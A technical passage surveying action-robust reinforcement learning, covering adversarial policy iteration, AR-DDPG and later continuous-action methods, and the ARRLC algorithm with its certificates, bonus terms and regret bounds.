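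| Round | Adversary's route | Adversary's action at N and W | Agent's best route | Computed value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | rewards 1 and 0.8 | short | 4.74 |
| 2 | long | rewards 0 and 0.7 | long | 3.65 |
| 3 | short | rewards 0 and 0.7 | long | 3.55 |

In the second round the adversary picks "long" because W looked worse than N when failures were harmless. Once the adversary does damage at N, N becomes worse than W, so the adversary changes its route. Another update does not change its policy, so the procedure ends with v* = 3.55 at the start.

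#### How fast it converges

Tessler and colleagues prove that each round reduces the largest error in any state to at most γ times its previous value. They do this by bounding the new value, $v_{k+1}$, from both sides. It can't fall below v*, because the agent always plays its best response and would get v* even against a perfect adversary. It also can't exceed the result of substituting $v_k$ once into the optimality equation, whose largest error is at most γ times that of $v_k$. With γ = 0.9, the error is therefore at most one hundredth of the original after 44 rounds. In the two-route problem the largest error falls much faster, from 1.37 to 0.10 and then to zero.

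The computed values approach v* from above, so stopping early is risky. After the first round the agent's policy is "short", which has a computed value of 4.74 against the harmless adversary but earns 3.32 against the worst one.

Tessler and colleagues note that the two players can swap roles without losing the convergence guarantee. After the swap, the procedure finds the worst adversary for the agent's current policy and improves that policy one step at a time. Each computed value is now the robust value of a policy the designer could use, so this order is safer for anyone who may have to stop before convergence. In the example, starting from "short", the values are 3.32 and then 3.55.

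#### The softer variant

In the soft variant, the adversary moves only part of the way to its new policy:

$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k+\eta\,\bar\pi,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the policy from step 2 and η is a step size between 0 and 1. Tessler and colleagues introduced it as a bridge to neural networks, which learn by following gradients. The gradient of the agent's value with respect to the adversary's probabilities gives each replacement a weight proportional to its Q-value. Moving all probability to the lowest weight reduces the value fastest, and this is exactly the choice in step 2. A gradient method and policy iteration therefore push the adversary in the same direction, and at η = 1 the two procedures are identical.

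The guaranteed factor per round becomes

$$\|v_k-v^*\|_\infty\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\|v_{k-1}-v^*\|_\infty .$$

With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and reducing the error to one hundredth may take 459 rounds instead of 44. But Tessler and colleagues expect the soft variant to suffer less from errors in individual steps, as similar cautious updates do in ordinary policy iteration. They did not prove this. One obstacle they name is that a small change in the adversary's policy can completely change the agent's best response.

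The two-route problem has such a point, where the agent's best route flips from "short" to "long" as the adversary's weight on the reward of 0 at N passes 0.741. With η = 0.1 and the same harmless start, this weight grows slowly, from 0.718 after twelve updates to 0.746 after thirteen. A small estimation error near that point would make the agent choose the wrong route, but the loss would be small because the two routes are almost equally good there.

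#### What the procedure needs to know

Both steps require knowledge of the rewards and transitions. Step 1 can use any solver, including an algorithm that learns from simulated experience. But the adversary changes each round, so the designer would then face a new learning problem each time, and the theorem assumes an exact solution to every one. The theorem bounds the number of rounds but not the number of episodes within a round.

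### A constant opposing force

At every step of an NR-MDP, the environment receives the blended action

$$(1-w)\,a+w\,b,$$

where w is the adversary's share. Suppose the agent wants a torque of 0.5, the adversary opposes it with −1, and w = 0.1. The motor then applies 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 every time. In a PR-MDP with ρ = 0.1 and the same two actions, the motor applies 0.5 on nine steps out of ten and −1 on the tenth. The average torque is 0.35 in both cases. If rewards and transition probabilities were linear in the action, the two models would give the same values. They come apart when the effect of an action is curved, as it is for a robot that can absorb a steady drag but falls over after one hard shove.

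Tessler and colleagues link the steady force to uncertainty about mass, because a heavier robot behaves somewhat as if something were pushing against its movements.

#### Why the agent may need to randomise

A deterministic policy is enough in the PR-MDP but not always in an NR-MDP. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a process that has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. The reward is therefore largest when the executed action is −1 or 1.

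Let w = 0.1. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. Playing −1 has the same result, and any smaller action does worse. If the adversary has to commit first, its best choice is 0, and the agent then gets 0.9² = 0.81. The order of commitment therefore matters when both players use fixed actions:

$$\max_a\min_b\big((1-w)a+wb\big)^2=(1-2w)^2\;<\;\min_b\max_a\big((1-w)a+wb\big)^2=(1-w)^2\qquad\text{for }0<w\le\tfrac12 .$$

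Now let the agent toss a fair coin between 1 and −1. Its expected reward is

$$\tfrac12\big((1-w)+wb\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(-(1-w)+wb\big)^2=(1-w)^2+w^2b^2,$$

which is at least 0.81 whatever the adversary does. (The published appendix has b where the last term should have b².) A push that hurts one side of the coin helps the other, so the adversary can do no better than to stay at zero. Under occasional replacement at ρ = 0.1, an agent that always plays 1 earns 0.9 in the same problem, and a coin would add nothing.

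The coin flip helps only if the adversary chooses its push before seeing the result. An adversary that saw the agent's action would always push the other way and bring the reward back to 0.64. A heavier body also responds to the action, because its inertia opposes whichever movement the robot makes. Randomising can therefore raise the reward in the formal model without protecting against the mass errors that motivate the model.

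Policy iteration for the NR-MDP still reduces the error by a factor of γ in each round. But the second step becomes a small game in every state, in which the agent uses randomised policies, and the gradient no longer points to the game's solution. The convergence guarantee for the soft variant covers only the PR-MDP.

### Neural networks in place of tables

A robot's joint angles and speeds take infinitely many values, so tables and exact solvers don't work. Tessler and colleagues started from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a learning method for continuous actions that trains two neural networks. The actor outputs an action for each state, and the critic estimates the Q-value of that action. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's estimate.

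Their action-robust version, AR-DDPG, adds a second actor for the adversary, which training shifts in the direction that lowers the estimate. Write μ(s) for the agent's action and $\bar\mu(s)$ for the adversary's. The critic learns from the targets

$$\text{PR-MDP:}\quad r+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)\,Q(s',\mu(s'))+\rho\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\big],$$

$$\text{NR-MDP:}\quad r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\,(1-w)\,\mu(s')+w\,\bar\mu(s')\big).$$

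The first target follows the robust Bellman optimality equation, with the two actors' outputs in place of the maximum and minimum. AR-DDPG takes N gradient steps for the agent, then one for the adversary, rather than solving for the agent's best response in each round. Tessler and colleagues call the method a heuristic because convergence isn't guaranteed with neural networks. In the NR-MDP, the best policy may also be stochastic, which AR-DDPG's deterministic actor can't represent.

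#### The experiments of 2019

Tessler and colleagues ran their tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They first searched for good settings on a single task, Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop. They tried 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for the failure probability or the adversary's share, ratios of 2, 5, 10 and 20 agent steps per adversary step, and three exploration methods, with five random seeds per configuration. They then evaluated the final policy over 100 episodes without an adversary, on robots whose mass differed from that of the training robot. The baseline was ordinary DDPG with its best exploration method.

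The PR-MDP did best at a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.15. Results for the NR-MDP were often competitive but followed no clear pattern, and small changes in the settings could alter them radically. For the remaining tasks, Tessler and colleagues fixed both ρ and w at 0.1. The PR-MDP agent took ten steps for each adversary step, while the NR-MDP agent took only one, a ratio outside the listed range.

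Tessler and colleagues then tested the policies on further MuJoCo tasks under two kinds of disturbance. One replaced the chosen action with a random one at a given probability, and the other changed the robot's mass. They report returns only as curves, so the differences are hard to quantify. The PR-MDP beat the NR-MDP on Hopper but not on every task. In most tasks both did better than the DDPG baseline, even with no disturbance. On the inverted pendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the PR-MDP did worse than the baseline. They suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit other tasks, and that an adversary with too much control may have kept the agent from learning to balance the pole.

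The gain without disturbances is the most surprising of these results. Tessler and colleagues interpret it as regularisation, in which planning for an adversary steers learning away from policies that fit training conditions too closely. But the adversary also makes the agent visit states it would otherwise miss. The PR-MDP agent beat the baseline even without added exploration noise.

To separate the two effects, they kept the robust targets but trained agents on experience that the adversary had not disturbed. The NR-MDP retained most of its advantage. The PR-MDP needed the adversary's interference as well as the robust targets, so better exploration probably explains part of its gain.

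In another experiment, Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the agent, and performance fell. This contradicted the theory, under which it should make no difference for the PR-MDP which player is optimised more thoroughly. But they kept the total number of steps constant, so the agent also received less training, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that or a flaw in the method caused the drop.

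The experiments did not measure robust value, because neither the random replacements nor the changed masses are worst cases. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) comes closer to measuring it by freezing the trained agent and training a new adversary against it, on four MuJoCo tasks with five seeds. The measured return is still only an upper estimate of the robust value, because training may have missed a stronger adversary.

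### Later methods for continuous actions

Most work since 2019 has used the NR-MDP or a close variant rather than random replacement. Researchers have focused on three practical problems: how strong to make the adversary, how to train without a second actor, and how to shorten training.

#### Adjusting the adversary's strength

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained NR-MDP agents with a strong adversary (w = 0.2) and a weak one (w = 0.01). Training with the strong adversary markedly lowered returns in the undisturbed task on Hopper and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Training with the weak adversary gave about the same returns as ordinary training. But when the robot's mass changed, most agents trained with the strong adversary kept a larger share of their performance. Returns generally fell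 as w rose from 0 to 0.2, but not steadily, so a designer can't find the best value by simple interpolation.

Liu, Kuang and Wang's method, A2P, starts w at 0.1 and adjusts it during training according to the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. The published formula raises w when this distance is below its running average and lowers it when the distance is above, although the accompanying text describes weakening the attack when the actions are close. They combined A2P with soft actor-critic (SAC), a successor to DDPG, and tested it on four tasks, each with 121 combinations of mass and friction. A2P did better across these combinations than both plain SAC and SAC with a fixed w, and its training returns stayed close to those of plain SAC. They prove a contraction result for a fixed policy and a policy-improvement result, but do not bound the number of samples.

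#### Minimising over perturbations directly

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* replaces the blend with a bounded disturbance. The adversary adds a vector δ to the action, and no component of δ may exceed κ in absolute value. Actions range from −1 to 1, and κ was 0.15 to 0.3 depending on the task. As with the blend, the adversary disturbs every action instead of replacing some at random.

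The method does without an adversary network. A second critic, $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$, estimates the value under the worst future disturbances, using the target

$$r+\gamma\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}Q_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(s',\mu(s')+\delta\big).$$

The algorithm approximates the minimum with 15 to 20 gradient steps on δ. It then trains the actor on a weighted mixture of the ordinary critic and the worst-case critic, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary one. In OA-TD3, the version built on the DDPG successor TD3, the actor gradients from the two critics sometimes conflict. The algorithm then removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other.

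The table gives average returns without disturbance before the slash and under the strongest attack tested after it. This attack uses a worst-case critic trained against each policy. The middle column shows the better result from AR-DDPG's two criteria for each task and condition.

| Task | TD3 | Better of PR-MDP and NR-MDP | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6228 / 2853 |
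| Walker2d | 3953 / 740 | 2616 / 1070 | 4725 / 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155 / 621 | 2865 / 806 | 3618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 / 2941 | 1461 / 676 | 12088 / 3228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest average in every cell, and its margin under attack is large on Ant. On Walker2d under attack, the averages of 1172 and 1070 have reported spreads of 317 and 229, so they don't establish an advantage over the older criteria. The attack also resembles the disturbance OA-TD3 trains for, while the PR-MDP prepares an agent for a different one.

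In the middle column, the 2019 methods fall below plain TD3 in every undisturbed task. Part of the gap may come from the underlying learner, since the comparison used the settings that Tessler and colleagues recommended for a method built on DDPG, a weaker algorithm than TD3. A fair test of the criteria would train all of them with the same learner. Still, Tessler and colleagues compared their method with DDPG alone when they found that robust training improves undisturbed performance, and these figures do not support extending that finding to newer baselines.

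The minimisation over δ slows training. On Walker2d, OA-TD3 took 5.41 hours and TD3 took 1.87 hours for the same number of steps. OA-TD3 reached TD3's undisturbed return after about half of those steps, in 2.70 hours.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* also gives a proof that exact policy iteration converges to the best policy, but the last step swaps a maximum over single actions with a minimum over disturbances. The squared-reward example shows why this fails. With κ = 0.2, an agent that must choose its action first gets 0.64, whereas one that responds to a fixed disturbance gets at least 1. The proof works if the policy may randomise and the disturbance can't depend on the action drawn, but OA-TD3 uses a deterministic policy. Either way, the theorem assumes exact calculation, so it gives no finite-sample guarantee.

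#### Searching the corners

Kim and Shibuya keep the NR-MDP's blended action but remove the adversary network. Their algorithm, EAR-DDPG, instead finds a harmful action in each state by minimising the critic. If each of n motors accepts a force between −B and B, the adversary's possible actions form a box with $2^n$ corners. EAR-DDPG evaluates the critic at every corner in parallel and takes the lowest value.

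Checking only the corners is an approximation that relies on a small w, which keeps the blended action in a small region where a simple function can approximate the critic. If the critic is nearly linear there, its minimum over the box is at a corner. If the region surrounds a peak, the critic is concave there and the minimum is again at a corner. Kim and Shibuya describe this second case as convex, but it should be concave, since a convex function can have its minimum inside the box.

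In Kim and Shibuya's experiment on Hopper with w = 0.1, EAR-DDPG took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 training steps, about 44% less than the 6.54 seconds AR-DDPG took when agent and adversary received equal numbers of updates. The two were about equally robust across body masses from 0.1 to 2.1 times the original. AR-DDPG with one adversary update for every ten agent updates was as fast as EAR-DDPG, at 3.67 seconds, but Kim and Shibuya warn that updating the adversary less often typically makes the agent less robust.

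Hopper has three motors and therefore eight corners. Ant has eight motors and 256 corners. A body with 17 motors would have 131,072 corners, too many to evaluate for every state in a training batch without further approximation. The evidence so far comes from one task, and the method has no finite-sample guarantee.

*Neetyabhas* (2026) applies the NR-MDP outside robotics, to simulated public policy. The adversary's share represents people who act against a directive, such as those who break a lockdown. Occasionally replacing the whole action might fit some of these cases better, since a person who ignores an order does something else entirely. *Neetyabhas* trains its policies with DDPG and TD3 and notes that no theoretical bounds exist once neural networks approximate the decision process.

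## ARRLC: learning with upper and lower value estimates

Liu and colleagues designed ARRLC (Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates) for the episodic process with finitely many states and actions, where a finite-sample guarantee is possible. The learner knows neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities and estimates both from simulated episodes. It keeps an upper estimate $\overline Q$ and a lower estimate $\underline Q$ of every robust Q-value. The agent's action maximises the upper estimate, and the adversary's action minimises the lower one.

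### Optimism for the agent, pessimism for the adversary

An optimistic learner assigns each action the highest value consistent with the data so far, then takes the action with the highest assigned value. Suppose it has tried "right" many times and knows that its value is between 2.9 and 3.1, but has tried "up" only twice, so the value of "up" could be anywhere from 1 to 4. The learner tries "up" again. If "up" is worth 3.5, the learner has found a better action. If it is worth 1.5, its upper estimate soon drops below that of "right", and the learner stops trying it.

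In the robust Bellman optimality equation, the value of a state includes ρ times the Q-value of its worst action, so a rejected action still matters, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose three actions have robust Q-values of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5. To choose well in this state, the agent only has to know that the last two are worse than the first. But at ρ = 0.1 the state is worth 2.75, and it would be worth 2.80 if the worst action had a Q-value of 1.0. A robust learner therefore has to find out how bad the worst action is, because this affects whether the agent should enter the state.

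ARRLC's adversary chooses the action with the smallest lower estimate. An untried action has a lower estimate of 0, the least that any policy can earn, so the adversary treats it as potentially disastrous and tries it. If the action turns out to be harmless, its lower estimate rises and the adversary switches to another. The adversary's choices therefore drive exploration too, though only in the share ρ of steps that it controls. If it minimised upper estimates instead, it would avoid untried actions, which have the highest possible upper estimates, and could miss the one move that leads over a ledge.

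Researchers had already used such pairs of estimates for games. Optimistic Nash Q-learning, a model-free method in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), adds a bonus to one table of Q-values and subtracts it from another.

### One episode of the algorithm

Before the first episode, every upper estimate at step h equals H − h + 1, the most an agent can still earn, and every lower estimate equals 0. At each step of an episode the learner does the following:

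1. It observes the state s and picks the agent's action $\overline\pi_h(s)=\arg\max_a\overline Q_h(s,a)$ and the adversary's action $\underline\pi_h(s)=\arg\min_a\underline Q_h(s,a)$.
2. It executes the agent's action with probability 1 − ρ and the adversary's with probability ρ.
3. It adds one to the count $N_h(s,a)$ for the executed action a, and one to the count for the next state that followed. From these counts it updates the average reward $\hat r_h(s,a)$ and the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$.

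After step H the learner plans for the next episode. It works backwards from the last step and recomputes the estimates for every state and action it has tried at that step in any episode so far:

$$\overline Q_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h+1,\ \hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\theta_h(s,a)\Big\},$$

$$\underline Q_h(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\ \hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V_{h+1}(s')-\theta_h(s,a)\Big\}.$$

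Here θ is the bonus, which allows for sampling error. The learner then picks new actions for both players from these Q-values, and uses them to value the state:

$$\overline V_h(s)=(1-\rho)\,\overline Q_h\big(s,\overline\pi_h(s)\big)+\rho\,\overline Q_h\big(s,\underline\pi_h(s)\big),$$

$$\underline V_h(s)=(1-\rho)\,\underline Q_h\big(s,\overline\pi_h(s)\big)+\rho\,\underline Q_h\big(s,\underline\pi_h(s)\big).$$

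For example, suppose "right" has a lower estimate of 2.7 and an upper estimate of 3.7, and "down" has 0.7 and 3.3. The agent picks "right" because it has the larger upper estimate, and the adversary picks "down" because it has the smaller lower estimate. At ρ = 0.1, the state's upper value is 0.9 × 3.7 + 0.1 × 3.3 = 3.66, and its lower value is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 2.50.

The upper value can't fall below V* if the upper Q-values are valid. The agent's action has the highest upper estimate, so this estimate is at least the true Q-value of the best action. The upper estimate of the adversary's action is at least that action's true Q-value, which in turn is at least the Q-value of the worst action. A similar argument shows that the lower value can't exceed the robust value of the agent's current policy. With high probability, then, the following holds in every state and at every step:

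$$\overline V_h(s)\ \ge\ V_h^{*}(s)\ \ge\ V_h^{\overline\pi}(s)\ \ge\ \underline V_h(s).$$

The gap between a state's upper and lower value estimates is a weighted average of the gaps for the two chosen actions. In the example it is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 1.16. Each weight is the probability that the learner executes that action, so it collects most of its data on the action with the larger weight.

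ARRLC adds data from both players' moves to the same counts. If the adversary pushes the robot down, the learner finds out where "down" leads, just as it would if the agent had chosen the move. Algorithms for general two-player games can't pool data this way, because the result of an agent's action may depend on the opponent's. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the Nash-VI method needs a number of episodes proportional to AB, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the agent and the opponent. On a grid with four moves there are 16 action pairs, while ARRLC only has to learn about four actions in each state and step.

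### The four terms of the bonus

The bonus of Liu and colleagues is

$$\theta=\underbrace{\sqrt{2\sigma^2\iota/N}}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{2\hat r\,\iota/N}}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{W/H}_{\text{width}}+\underbrace{\big(8H^2+\tfrac73H+\tfrac73\big)\,\iota/N}_{\text{correction}} .$$

Here N is the number of visits $N_h(s,a)$, $\hat r$ is the average reward, and ι = log(2SAHK/δ). σ² is the variance of the midpoint between the upper and lower values at the next state, and W is the expected gap between those values. Both use the estimated transition probabilities. The logarithm appears because the bounds must hold for all states, actions, steps and K episodes at once.

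The variance term covers errors in the transition probabilities. It is zero when an action always leads to the same state and large when the action leads to safety or disaster with similar probability, since the learner then needs many more samples to estimate the average. The term should use the variance of V*, but V* is unknown, so the algorithm uses the midpoint between the upper and lower values instead.

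The reward term covers errors in the average reward. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so $\hat r$ can replace the variance.

The width term corrects for using the midpoint. V* can lie anywhere between the lower and upper values, so its variance may exceed the midpoint's, and the possible excess grows with the gap between the two values. The term adds 1/H of the expected gap at the next step. This small share limits how much the gap grows as planning moves backwards. The bonus is added to the upper value and subtracted from the lower one, so each step multiplies the gap by up to 1 + 2/H. With H = 100, this compounds to a factor of about 7 over all 100 steps, whereas a share of 1/10 would give a factor of about 80 million.

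The correction term sums the errors that shrink as 1/N. The reward estimate contributes 7ι/(3N), the transition estimate contributes 7Hι/(3N), and replacing the variance of V* with that of the midpoint contributes 8H²ι/N. The correction term falls faster than the two square roots as N grows, so it does not affect the leading term of the regret bound. At realistic numbers of visits, however, it is by far the largest of the four terms.

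### Certificates

The certificate of the policy in episode k is the interval from $\underline V_1(s_1)$ to $\overline V_1(s_1)$. With high probability, it contains both the policy's robust value and the best robust value, so the policy's value is below the best by at most the width of the interval. If the certificate runs from 37 to 45, the policy earns at least 37 on average even under the worst replacements, no policy can guarantee an average above 45, and the shortfall is at most 8.

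Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced certificates in *Policy Certificates* for uses such as healthcare. They observed that a learner's performance can drop sharply when it starts to explore a new part of the problem, and that a regret bound doesn't show in which episodes this happens. With a certificate before each episode, a doctor could step in whenever the guaranteed outcome is too poor. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes certificates as a natural way to decide when to deploy a policy, with the designer releasing it only once the certificate's width falls below the required tolerance.

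A certificate concerns the expected reward, so a robot with a guaranteed average reward of 37 may still fall off the ledge in any one episode. Dann and colleagues mention certificates for such risks as future work.

ARRLC stores the policy with the narrowest certificate so far and returns it at the end, because later policies can be worse than earlier ones. The narrowest width is at most the average width, so a bound on the sum of all widths also limits the stored policy's shortfall. An algorithm without certificates has to draw one of its K policies at random, as in the argument of Jin and colleagues, with no check on whether that policy is good.

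However, the policy with the narrowest certificate may not have the best guarantee. Suppose one policy has a certificate from 36 to 44 and a later one has a certificate from 39 to 48. ARRLC keeps the first because its width is 8 rather than 9. But both intervals contain the same best robust value, which therefore can't exceed 44, so the second policy falls short of it by at most 5. A simple alternative, which is not in the preprint, is to store the policy with the highest lower end. Its guarantee is never worse than that of ARRLC's rule, because the gap between the highest lower end and the lowest upper end is at most the width of the narrowest interval.

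Dann and colleagues also tested how well certificates track actual performance. They used a related algorithm for problems whose rewards depend on context, such as the type of customer in a call centre, and changed the mix of contexts halfway through a run of 4 million episodes. The certificates widened when performance dropped, and their correlation with the true shortfall, which the algorithm couldn't observe, was 0.94. The simulated problem had only 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps.

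#### What ARRLC takes from ORLC

ARRLC takes most of its structure from ORLC (Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Certificates), Dann and colleagues' algorithm for the ordinary problem. Both alternate between sampling an episode and planning backwards with upper and lower estimates, and both have the same width term in their bonuses. Earlier optimistic algorithms had no lower estimates, so they relied on an intricate indirect argument to bound how far their upper estimates could be from V*. Dann and colleagues realised that the lower estimate needed for the certificate also provides this bound directly. In their analysis, certificates therefore make exploration more efficient as well as more transparent.

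ARRLC adds an adversary to ORLC. In ORLC, the lower estimates influence the agent's choices only through the bonus, and the learner always executes the agent's action. In ARRLC, the lower estimates also determine the adversary's action, and both the upper and lower estimates of a state's value weight the agent's action by 1 − ρ and the adversary's by ρ. When ρ = 0, the adversary has no effect and the planning step has the same form as in ORLC.

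ORLC assumes that an action has the same effects at every step, so it can pool visits from different steps, while ARRLC counts visits separately for each step. ARRLC's bonus contains the total number of episodes K, so the designer has to fix the length of the run in advance, whereas ORLC's bonus depends on the number of visits so far and works for runs of any length.

#### A weak point in the proof

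The lower end of the certificate is harder to justify than the upper end. The upper estimate must be at least V*, which is fixed before any data arrive, so standard inequalities limit how far a sample average of V* is likely to differ from its true mean. The lower estimate must be at most the robust value of the current policy, and the learner computed that policy from the same data. Dann and colleagues warn that the inequalities can't simply be applied here, because the function being averaged is itself random.

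They solve the problem by building the lower estimate around V* and allowing separately for the difference between V* and the value of the current policy. This adds a factor of S to the correction term. The 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues applies the inequality directly to the current policy's value, which leaves a gap in the proof. The same fix should work for ARRLC. It would raise the correction term by a factor of about S, but the extra regret is of the same order as the S²AH³ term already in its regret bound.

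### How large the bonus is in practice

The grid has S = 48 and A = 4. With episodes of H = 100 steps, K = 10,000 episodes and a permitted error probability of δ = 0.05, ι = log(7.68 × 10⁹), or about 22.8. The table gives the largest value each term can take at the first step of an episode, after 100 and 10,000 visits to the same action in the same state.

| Term of the bonus | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
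|---|---|---|
| Variance | 33.4 | 3.3 |
| Reward | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Width | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correction | 18,263 | 183 |

No policy can earn more than 100 in an episode, so a correction of 183 makes the estimates useless. The term alone stays above 100 until a combination of state, action and step has about 18,000 visits. But the run has only 10,000 episodes, and the learner passes each step once per episode, so no combination can get that many visits. Every upper estimate therefore stays at its maximum and every lower estimate at 0 for the whole run.

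All actions therefore tie, for both the agent and the adversary. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list would take that action in every state of every episode and hardly explore. The certificate stays at 0 to 100. Since ARRLC stores a policy only if its certificate is narrower than H = 100, it finishes without storing one.

Even 18,000 visits would not be enough. While the upper estimates for the next step are at their maximum, the upper estimate at the current step can drop only if the average reward and the bonus total less than 1. Likewise, the first lower estimate can rise above 0 only if the bonus is smaller than the average reward. The bonus therefore has to fall below 1 before any estimate changes, and the correction term alone makes that take about 1.8 million visits. A longer run also increases ι, which raises the minimum to about 2.3 million episodes.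 Liu and colleagues report a training time of roughly 5 seconds per 100 episodes on a grid of this size, so the learner would run for about 31 hours before any estimate changed.

Part of this excess comes from loose bounds in the proof. The step that replaces the variance of V* produces the quantity $\sqrt{4HW\iota/N}$, where W is the expected gap at the next step. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this is at most W/H + H²ι/N, so H² could replace the preprint's 8H². The proof also uses H as the range of the next state's value, but H − h would suffice because only H − h steps remain. With both changes, the correction term at the last step falls from 1.8 million/N to about 53/N. At the first step it is still 23 after 10,000 visits, and the certificate of every policy still runs from 0 to 100.

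ORLC has the same problem. For the same S, A, H and δ, its correction term is about 22,000 after 10,000 visits. Dann and colleagues offer a second version with the same guarantees, which computes several valid bounds and uses the smallest. One of these bounds does not use variance, and at the first step it adds only about 3.2 to the upper estimate after 10,000 visits. The corresponding bound for the lower estimate is about 44, because it has to hold for a policy that depends on the data. ARRLC could use such bounds too, but even additions that start at 3.2 and shrink to almost zero by the last step total about 160 over an episode.

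The constants in the bonus are thus there for the proof, which is about how the number of episodes grows with S, A, H and 1/ε. A working implementation has to shrink them, for example by multiplying the correction term by a small factor tuned on test problems. Exploration can still work well with a smaller bonus, but the certificate is then no longer guaranteed to hold. A designer who needs a reliable figure would have to measure the final policy's robust value separately, by training an adversary against it in the simulator.

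### What the learner needs

ARRLC requires a simulator in which the learner controls the actions of both players. On a physical robot, it would deliberately execute the most harmful action it knows of, about ten times per episode at ρ = 0.1. A simulator that generates its own failures isn't enough if the learner can't choose the replacement actions. Suppose the simulated joint always slips to the left. The agent stops trying "down" once the upper estimate for "down" falls below that of a better action, and the simulated failures never produce "down" either. If the gap between the upper and lower estimates for "down" is still 20 at that point, it adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the gap for the state, and further episodes may never reduce this amount.

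ARRLC only needs to run complete episodes from the fixed starting state, which is a milder requirement than in much other work on robust learning. He, Liu and colleagues note in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* that most studies of learning under changed transition probabilities assume either a simulator that accepts queries about any state and action, or existing data with good coverage. Both assumptions avoid the problem of exploration, which ARRLC has to handle itself.

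The designer also has to supply ρ. The learner can't estimate it, because it generates all the failures in training itself. If the true failure probability is higher than the chosen ρ, the lower end of the certificate no longer guarantees anything. If it is lower, the guarantee holds but the policy may be too cautious. The estimated rewards and transitions don't depend on ρ, so the designer can correct it later by repeating the planning step on the same data, although the estimates may be less precise for states that matter more under the new value.

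Finally, the learner has to see which action was executed. Suppose ρ = 0.2 at the narrow place N from the two-route example, where the two actions earn 1 and 0. A learner that credits every outcome to the intended action estimates the better action's average reward as 0.8. It then accounts for failures again when planning, and values N at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 instead of the correct 0.8. It also learns nothing about the action that the adversary executed.

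Deliberate interference can do far more damage to a learner that doesn't notice it. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms* (Liu, 2024) studies attackers who change a learner's actions during training, before they reach the environment. It proves that an attacker can force any efficient learner, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, to follow a policy of the attacker's choice. Against a standard optimistic form of Q-learning, the total amount of tampering needed grows only logarithmically. ARRLC has no defence against this kind of attack, because it learns correct transition probabilities only if its record of executed actions is correct.

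## Why the regret bound for ARRLC holds

Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of ARRLC after K episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}\;\iota+S^2AH^3\,\iota^2,$$

where ι = log(2SAHK/δ), as in the bonus. With the same probability, the policy that ARRLC returns is within ε of the best robust value once K is at least of order

$$\frac{SAH^3\iota^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{S^2AH^3\iota^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

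"Of order" means up to a constant factor that is the same for every problem. The failure probability ρ appears in neither bound. Liu and colleagues again describe both rates as minimax optimal in the journal version, as does Liu in the dissertation of the same year.

The first term of the regret bound grows with the square root of K, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term hardly grows with K, but it is large. On the 48-cell grid with four moves and 100 steps, S²AH³ is about 9.2 billion. No episode can lose more than H, so regret can never exceed HK. Even with the constants and logarithms set to 1, the theorem does not improve on that limit for this grid until K reaches about 92 million.

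### Estimates that are reliable all at once

The proof begins by listing inequalities that hold together with high probability, and everything after that is ordinary algebra. The main inequality concerns the average value of the next state. The learner computes this average with estimated transition probabilities, and the empirical Bernstein inequality limits the error after N visits:

$$\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)-P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big)V^*_{h+1}(s')\Big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\iota}{N}}+\frac{7H\iota}{3N}.$$

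Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of V* at the next state under the estimated probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality is cruder because it uses only the fact that the values lie between 0 and H. It bounds the error by $H\sqrt{\iota/(2N)}$. For H = 100, ι = 22.8 and N = 10,000, Hoeffding's bound is 3.4. If the next state's value has a standard deviation of 5, the variance is 25 and Bernstein's bound is 0.34 + 0.53 = 0.87.

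A similar inequality covers the average rewards, and another covers each estimated probability $\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ separately. Each inequality can fail with a small probability, and these probabilities add up to about (S + 10)δ over the whole proof. Replacing δ with δ/(S + 10) throughout reduces the total to δ and increases ι by at most a constant factor.

### The ordering of the four values

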